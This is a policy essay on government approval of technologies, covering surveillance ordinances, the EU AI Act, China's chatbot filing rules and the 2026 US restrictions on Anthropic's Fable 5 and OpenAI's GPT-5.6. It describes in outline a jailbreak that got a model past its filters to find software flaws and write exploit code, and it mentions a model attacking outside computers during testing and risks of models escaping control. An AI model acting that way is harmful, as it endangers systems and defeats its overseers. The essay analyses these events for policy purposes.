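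In Oakland, the police must publish a report on a surveillance tool's likely effects and a policy for its use, and an advisory commission reviews both. The council may approve the tool only if it decides that "the benefits to the community of the surveillance technology outweigh the costs", that the proposal protects civil liberties, and that no cheaper or less intrusive alternative would work as well.

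Refusals seem to be rare, although reliable national counts are hard to find. Seattle's council reviewed more than two dozen tools that city departments already used, and appears to have approved them all. In 2023 San Diego's council approved streetlight cameras with licence-plate readers even though its privacy board had recommended rejecting them. Councils sometimes reconsider their approvals. Cambridge, Massachusetts, approved licence-plate cameras in 2025 and paused them later that year because of concerns about who could get the data.

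A low refusal rate might mean that councils defer to the police, or that the police propose only what they expect councils to approve. Either way, the test is hard to apply. The police can describe crimes that a camera helped to solve, but there is no standard measure of the harm of recording where everyone drives. Voters can also lose patience with the process. In March 2024, San Franciscans passed a measure that lets the police use a new tool for a year before they have to submit a policy for approval.

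Even a narrowly defined use can be hard to keep within its limits. Young, Katell and Krafft reported in 2019 that Seattle officials had in some cases failed to recognise that a surveillance tool relied on machine learning. A council may approve a camera for reading licence plates, and a later software update may let the camera search for faces or unusual behaviour. Unless the law treats that update as a new use, the council does not get to vote on it.

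### Live facial recognition in Europe

The EU's AI Act bans the police from using live facial recognition in public places except to search for particular victims or missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in certain serious crimes.

A country must first pass its own law to allow any of these uses. A court or an independent authority must authorise each operation in advance, and may do so only if objective evidence shows that it is necessary and proportionate. The authority must weigh how serious, likely and widespread the harm would be without the system against the system's effects on everyone's rights. It also limits when and where the police may use the system and whom they may look for. In an emergency the police can start without authorisation, but they must apply for it within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop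 and delete the data.

This comes close to the two-stage model for AI, since legislators decide whether to allow a class of uses and an independent body decides each case. It works because the police can say whom they are looking for, where and for how long. A judge could not apply the same test to a general model that millions of people will use for purposes they have not yet thought of.

The public may not agree with the Act's practice of sorting systems by use. Lima and colleagues note that in the consultation before the Act, 55% of businesses but only 39% of citizens supported limiting mandatory requirements to high-risk systems. They also point out that companies often judge for themselves whether a system poses a significant risk.

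### China's filing system

China reviews general-purpose chatbots before the public can use them. Its rules on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing for any public service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, companies wait for officials to accept the filing before they launch, so it works much like prior approval. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had listed 302 services by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025, and the total has grown since then. The regulator publishes the names of services that pass, but not the number that fail.

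The technical standard makes this possible by replacing a vague aim with numerical tests. It lists 31 risks, from content that violates "core socialist values" to discrimination and breaches of privacy. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all of them. At least 90% of the answers to a sample of at least 1,000 questions must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The last rule helps protect the benefits, because a developer cannot pass with a chatbot that refuses everything.

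China's system shows that a government can review hundreds of general-purpose services without stopping the industry. But it mainly checks what chatbots write, which is far easier to test by sampling than whether a model could evade human control or help someone make a virus. A 90% pass rate would be far too low for either danger. The rules also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so most internal deployments aren't covered. A censorship test is also a poor model for democratic countries, and the public has no say in the decisions.

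### A permit for each deployment

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes making permission for AI as specific as a robotaxi permit. An authority would approve a deployment rather than a model in general. Saparning defines a deployment as the model together with its data, the actions it can take, the people who supervise it, its technical controls and its intended use. The same model could be lawful for scheduling hospital appointments in one country and unlawful for diagnosing patients in another.

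Each deployment would receive five scores from 0 to 100, for risk, alignment with human goals, effects on third parties, human control, and the quality of its records. The legislature or regulator would set minimum scores for each field, and a high score on one measure could not make up for a low score on another. For the minimums to work, a high score for risk would have to mean that the system is safe.

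Suppose a hospital wants an AI system to decide which patients a doctor should see first, and the system must score at least 70 in every area. It scores 90, 85, 80 and 75 in the first four but only 60 for its records, so the authority refuses it. The system may still fail after the hospital improves the records, because in safety-critical fields the lower end of each score's margin of error must also reach the minimum. A control score of 75 with a margin of eight points could be as low as 67.

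An approved deployment would get a digital certificate with its conditions and an expiry date, which hospitals and insurers could check automatically. The authority could revoke it after a serious incident. Anyone could also confirm that nobody had altered the evidence since the decision.

The scheme would make clear who had permission to do what, but the scores could look more precise than they are. Keeping unalterable records would not fix a bad test. None of the five scores measures benefits, so a regulator would have to account for benefits when setting the minimum for each field. A model with 1,000 professional uses in 50 countries would need 50,000 certificates, and an update to the model could mean reviewing all of them again.

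### Risks that arise before any use

A more basic objection is that some of the worst dangers of a frontier model do not depend on an approved use. Thieves can steal a model before its developer has chosen any customers. A model can attack outside computers during testing, as an Anthropic model did. A developer can use a model internally to build a more dangerous successor, and terrorists who want help with a pathogen will not seek approval for that use.

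A robotaxi company can certify that its cars will not drive themselves outside their approved domain. AI developers have no equally reliable way to confine a general model. They can filter its answers, check customers' identities or limit the tools it can use, but people find ways around filters, and customers can lie about their purpose. The same explanation of how a virus spreads may help a vaccine researcher or an attacker.

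Approving uses one at a time can also hide a danger that the uses share. Suppose 1,000 organisations use the same model, and each deployment has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing badly in a given year. If the failures are independent, about one deployment will fail each year, which society can probably handle. If a single flaw in the model causes all the failures, most years will have none, but about once in 1,000 years all 1,000 deployments will fail together. A regulator reviewing only one use would see the same 1 in 1,000 risk in both cases.

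Supporters of regulating uses can rightly reply that approving a model does not make every use of it safe. A model that could never help anyone build a weapon might still give bad medical advice, and a health regulator is better placed to judge that than a specialist in frontier AI. This supports having both kinds of approval rather than approval of uses alone. The EU has combined rules for uses with a Code of Practice for general-purpose models, while the main US bills on frontier AI focus on the model and its developer.

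Approving a use and approving a general model need different standards. A regulator can often count the benefits of a bounded use, so it makes sense to weigh them against the harms. The benefits of a general model come mostly from uses that do not exist yet, so a developer can make its estimate as large as it likes. For the model itself, a regulator would do better to set a fixed limit on the dangers that every use shares, such as theft, weapons misuse and loss of control. If a model exceeded that limit for general release, the regulator could still approve a narrow deployment whose controls brought the risk below it, such as use by cancer researchers on secure machines.

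When two regulators share oversight, some problems can also go unhandled by either. At a 2023 hearing of the utilities commission, San Francisco complained about how the cars behaved around fire crews, which was mainly a matter for the DMV. An AI law should make one body responsible for any danger that appears in many uses at once, and let that body suspend the model everywhere.

Some of California's methods would work for general models too. A regulator could widen access in steps and require new evidence at each one. It could also suspend one function, such as the ability to run code on outside computers, and leave the rest available. Developers would have to report both incidents and how much people use their models, because a count of incidents means little without a measure of use, like miles driven for cars.

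Those methods help most with failures that are frequent, visible and small enough to learn from, and they stop working once the developer publishes the weights.

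## Government refusal in practice: the 2026 restrictions on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

California could suspend Cruise because the company needed a state permit to run its cars. Launching an AI model in June 2026 required no federal permit, but the US government still restricted two general models that month. It used export controls to force Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 offline, and it asked OpenAI to withhold GPT-5.6 from the general public, which the company did.

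### From Mythos to a voluntary review

In April, Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos model could quickly find and exploit decades-old flaws in widely used software, according to Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order* (2026). CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with leading financial executives. On 6 May, the economic adviser Kevin Hassett suggested a process to prove such models safe before release, "just like an FDA drug", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

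President Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but rejected the draft a few hours beforehand. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), he reportedly did so after his former AI adviser, the investor David Sacks, raised concerns. Some people involved wanted compulsory testing, but Sacks secured a voluntary scheme with a shorter testing period, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

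Trump signed the new version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. The Federal Register text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), makes the director of the National Security Agency responsible for deciding how good at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The tests behind that decision are classified. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order gives officials no power to refuse a model, and it states that nothing in these provisions authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The definition covers only hacking ability, so a model would not qualify because it could help someone make a biological virus.

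### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who used it to defend computer systems.

At 5:21pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model anywhere in the world. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

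Officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards. Fable 5 had identified several software flaws for them and written code showing how to exploit one. The report prompted concern in the White House about China's access to the model, according to risk analysts at RANE (2026).

On 26 June Commerce let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 became available again the next day. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards for releasing models. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose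 the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

### Twenty approved customers

Fable 5 was still offline when Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" for the company's next model. The government's request to restrict the launch came out of talks with the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

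OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June for roughly 20 customers, whom it did not name publicly. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company sent officials a list of names and they gave feedback. OpenAI judged that Sol, the strongest version, fell short of its "Critical" threshold for hacking. In tests on two web browsers, Sol found pieces of an attack but did not put together a complete one on its own.

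*Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the restriction as a short-term step and says this kind of process should not become the "long-term default". CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Quartz (2026) reports that the public got access on 9 July, after the administration approved a broad release.

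### A secret framework and a new task force

The administration finished the voluntary framework in early August and discussed it with the companies at the White House, but does not plan to publish it. According to Fortune (2026), the public cannot find out which models the framework covers, what its thresholds are or who the trusted partners are.

On 29 September Trump signed an order to replace the government's term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Five days later, after meeting the leaders of the largest American AI companies, he announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Bessent among its members. The public had played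 no formal part in the summer's decisions, but Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Trump said the Force would consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as companies.

*Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) notes that the Force has no statutory authority. The administration's September accord and the Force's 31 December deadline for external auditors therefore depend on companies' cooperation, backed by the implicit threat of another export letter.

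### How the decisions measure up

The seven questions for comparing approval systems can also be asked of improvised restrictions.

| | Anthropic, 12 June | OpenAI, 26 June |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A report of a jailbreak, three days after launch | A planned launch that OpenAI had described to officials |
| **Evidence** | Amazon's report and an unpublished government evaluation | CAISI's tests and OpenAI's answers |
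| **Standard** | "Unacceptable risk" of use by foreign military intelligence, with no threshold for the model itself | None published |
| **Decider** | Commerce Secretary | White House offices and cabinet members |
| **Default** | In use until the letter, then blocked until Commerce relented | No general release until officials agreed |
| **Remedy** | Licence required for every foreign user | Access for approved customers only |
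| **Appeal** | No procedure in the letters, though a customer sued | None |

Commerce did cite two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026): a law on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. But the letter's licence requirement covered all foreign nationals, including civilians in countries such as Canada. The letter also did not specify how capable a model, or how weak its safeguards, would have to be before Commerce would step in again.

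There is no public evidence that officials weighed the benefits before the letter went out. They cut off the people who were using Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws, along with the hackers they were worried about. Two weeks later they exempted organisations that defend critical infrastructure, which suggests that they by then recognised this harm.

Technical experts were involved, but it is hard to tell how much they influenced the first decision. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the action rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and pointed to CAISI as the body that does such work. He also confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said this kind of letter did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

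The government did not publish its reasons. The letter became public only because Bloomberg printed it on 16 June. Anthropic complained that the letter contained no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence.

### Was the danger real?

The government had good reason to act quickly. Fable 5 was Mythos 5 behind a set of filters, and Anthropic itself said that only the most skilled human experts could match Mythos 5 at finding and exploiting flaws. When officials hear that someone has bypassed the filters, they cannot know at first how much of the model's ability the method exposes. They can lift a mistaken order within days, but if they wait, foreign hackers may obtain working attacks that nobody can take back. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* strongly criticizes the administration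 but accepts that its action on Mythos may have been legitimate.

The case for keeping Fable 5 offline for 18 days is much weaker. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws. It also reports that every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration attack, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. If so, removing Fable 5 did almost nothing to reduce the danger described in Amazon's report.

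Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. But Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford and former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk beyond those that other public models also posed. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes him as saying that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the action. More than 80 security executives signed an open letter that called the threat overstated. Officials may have had secret evidence that would answer these critics, but they have not said so publicly in any detail.

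Part of the dispute was about what counts as a serious jailbreak. Anthropic had set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin. By its account, Amazon's technique got into that margin but did not reach the dangerous abilities behind it. Anthropic and several other companies, including Amazon, are now drafting a scale that would score a jailbreak on four things:

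- how much it adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily someone could discover it

The Commerce Department could have used a scale like this in June. With a score, Anthropic would have known what it had to fix, and outsiders could have checked the decision. But the companies should not set the passing mark, because the scale would determine when a government could stop their products.

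### The legal dispute

Export law restricts sending sensitive technology abroad and treats giving it to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Commerce has difficulty applying this to chatbots because users receive answers but never see the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes an earlier rule in which the export-control bureau said that potential access alone does not count as receiving a technology. Mayer Brown adds that the bureau had issued three opinions since 2009 treating remote use of software as outside its control. A bill before Congress would give the bureau power over remote access, which implies that it did not already have that power.

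Commerce could answer that a foreign company can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, so access slowly transfers the technology. The essay in *Harvard Law Review* finds this unconvincing, because people can also work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, yet export rules don't treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

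A legal technology company with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Even if the government won, export law would be a poor tool for approving AI. It governs foreign access, so it does not address misuse by Americans or the risk that a model escapes its developer's control. Americans lost access to Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign users.

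### A voluntary system with a threat behind it

OpenAI called its own restriction voluntary, but the government had just taken a competitor's best product off the market. Kessler said in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the June order. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the result "a backdoor licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan said there was no law, process or oversight behind the June decisions.

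The Center for American Progress worries most about favouritism. An administration could secretly give one political party's committee early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the other party's. It could also hold back a company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. No evidence has emerged that either happened. But Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court when the letter arrived, so outsiders could not easily tell whether the government was acting on security concerns or a grudge. Published criteria would also have protected officials acting in good faith.

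Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The bills before Congress would create such a process, though some are stronger than others. A good process would end the secrecy and provide an appeal, but any government that refuses a model would still face several practical limits.

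### Models in use inside the company

A ban on release still lets the developer use the model internally. The June order's review period comes before release to outside partners, so it doesn't apply to a model that stays inside the company. The Commerce letter did affect work inside Anthropic, but only by barring foreign employees. Their American colleagues needed no licence. Two months later, Anthropic disclosed Model 2, a more capable system that its staff were already using to automate engineering work.

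This matters most if the danger comes from AI that speeds up AI research or escapes during testing. Refusing a public release could make things worse by widening the gap between what a company can do privately and what outsiders know about. Refusal still keeps the model from millions of people who might misuse it. A law can also cover internal use, as the July text of the FRONTIER Act and the SAFE draft both do. An authority could then order a company to switch off an internal model, but only if it knew the model existed, so inspectors and whistleblower protection matter more here than for a public launch.

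### Open weights

The August framework applies only to closed models, according to TechCentral.ie (2026). It therefore does not cover open models, the only kind whose release nobody can reverse. Supporters of open models can point out that no open model had matched Mythos, so the most urgent danger came from closed models, but this argument will no longer hold once an open model catches up.

Export law offers little help once a model has been published, because it exempts software that is already widely available. A government can still make the model harder to use by ordering hosting companies to stop running it. Most people use the largest models through these companies because the hardware is expensive. Such an order would hinder casual misuse but not a foreign intelligence service with its own data centre. Smaller versions that run on ordinary computers would soon weaken its effect.

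### What a short delay can achieve

Foreign developers often produce a comparable model some months after an American company does. A refusal may therefore delay the risks by only a few months, but this can be enough to prevent a lot of harm if somebody uses the time.

Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in common software. If everyone gets it on the same day, attackers can find all 1,000. If defenders get it 30 days early and repair 5% of the remaining flaws each day, attackers will find about 215. If nobody has access during those 30 days, attackers can still find all 1,000 once it is released. By this reasoning, the restriction on GPT-5.6, which gave some organisations early access, was better designed than the original order on Mythos 5.

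A delay also gives testers time to find weaknesses in the safeguards. OpenAI planned two more weeks of human testing during its limited preview. A few weeks help less with other dangers. Hospitals cannot prepare for an engineered pandemic in a month, and when researchers don't know how to control a model, waiting helps only if they learn something in the meantime. An authority that orders a delay should therefore be able to name the work it expects people to finish in that time.

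### Prior restraint on speech

A prior restraint is an order that forbids speech before it happens. American courts are more hostile to these orders than to punishment afterwards, because the public never finds out what it missed. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, despite the government's claims about national security. If a model's answers or weights are speech, requiring a licence to release the model looks like requiring a licence to publish.

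The closest precedent also concerned export controls. In the 1990s the government required Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, to get a licence before publishing an encryption program. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that his source code was speech. It found the licensing rules unconstitutional because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion, with no firm deadline and no proper review by a court. The full court agreed to rehear the case, which cancelled the ruling, and the government relaxed its rules before the court could decide. The panel's criticisms would apply just as well to the letter of June 2026.

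The objection is strongest for conditions on what a model may output and for open weights, since publishing a file is a familiar form of expression. The lawsuit over Fable 5 also argues that the model and its answers are informational materials, which American sanctions law protects. The objection is much weaker for a model that acts, because breaking into a bank's computer systems, for example, does not express an opinion. Courts have not settled how to treat the cases in between. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

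Courts also allow some laws that affect speech if the government's purpose has nothing to do with the message. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose its American market, because Congress was worried about users' data. The government could defend a law aimed at a model's ability to hack computers or help make pathogens in a similar way, but not one that let officials reject a model for its political views.

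Even a valid law might have to limit the burden of proof on developers. In a 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that the censor had to go to court quickly and prove its case. If judges treated AI models like films, the government could not leave a developer waiting indefinitely for permission. Congress could reduce the danger by writing clear technical criteria, setting short deadlines and guaranteeing a prompt hearing before a judge.

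### Would refusal hand the lead to rivals?

Stamos said that if the administration wanted to beat China, the action against Fable 5 was "about the dumbest thing they could possibly do". Fortune (2026) quotes a similar complaint, that the administration's policy was "pushing the world to Chinese alternatives". Both complaints were about how this administration had acted. The general argument against any refusal by one country needs five premises:

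1. A rival country will soon deploy a system as capable as the one refused.
2. The rival's system will be just as dangerous, so the refusal makes nobody safer.
3. The refusal costs the country its technological lead.
4. Losing the lead is worse than the risk of deploying.
5. Rivals will not agree to refuse such systems too.

Kimi K2.7's performance supports the first premise for routine security work, but it does not show that a Chinese model could match Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered better than any other at exploiting flaws. A public release may also help rivals catch up, because distilling a model requires access to it, and Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of distilling its models.

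The second premise may hold for misuse, but it is usually false for loss of control, because each extra system adds its own chance of failure.

The third premise confuses a commercial lead with a technical lead. A company that cannot sell a model loses customers and revenue, but its researchers keep what they know and can keep improving the system. An 18-day interruption hardly affects who is ahead, but a refusal lasting years could, because investors would put their money elsewhere and engineers might follow.

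An example with invented numbers illustrates the fourth premise. Two countries can each deploy a system that has a 1% chance of causing a global catastrophe. The catastrophe would destroy everything each country values, a loss of 100, while falling behind the other country would be a loss of 5. If one country deploys, the other loses about 2 on average if it deploys too, and about 6 if it holds back. So both deploy and each loses about 2, although neither would have lost anything if both had held back.

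If the chance is instead 10% for each system, deploying as well brings an average loss of 19 and holding back brings 14.5, so the country should refuse even though its rival has gone ahead. With these numbers the answer changes at 5%, where the extra risk equals the harm of falling behind. A country that feared military defeat might put that harm far above 5 and accept a much larger risk. Rivalry is therefore a serious reason to deploy a system with a modest risk, but the argument fails if the risk is large enough, because people cannot benefit from a lead if they do not survive.

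### The case for agreement

In the 1% example, each country does better if both refuse, but each would have to trust the other to do so. Governments have managed this with other technologies when they could check compliance. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors visit reactors and measure fuel. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly built a huge weapons programme after signing it.

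AI falls between the two. A large training run needs a data centre full of specialised chips, which is hard to hide from satellites and suppliers. A finished model is a file, and an inspector could not easily tell whether a government was using one in secret. Countries could therefore check limits on training or public release more easily than a promise not to use a model internally. Only a few countries can build frontier models, so an agreement would not need to include every country. It would have to include China, whose leaders have their own reasons to fear a system that nobody can control.

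Supporters of the rivalry argument may object that negotiating an agreement takes years, while developing a model takes only months. That is a good reason to start with a narrow agreement, such as a shared definition of the most dangerous abilities and a duty to warn one another when a model has them. A country can also refuse a system for a fixed period and offer to extend the refusal if its rivals do the same. That offer is credible only if the country can lawfully stop its own companies, and it was unclear whether the United States could do so in June 2026.
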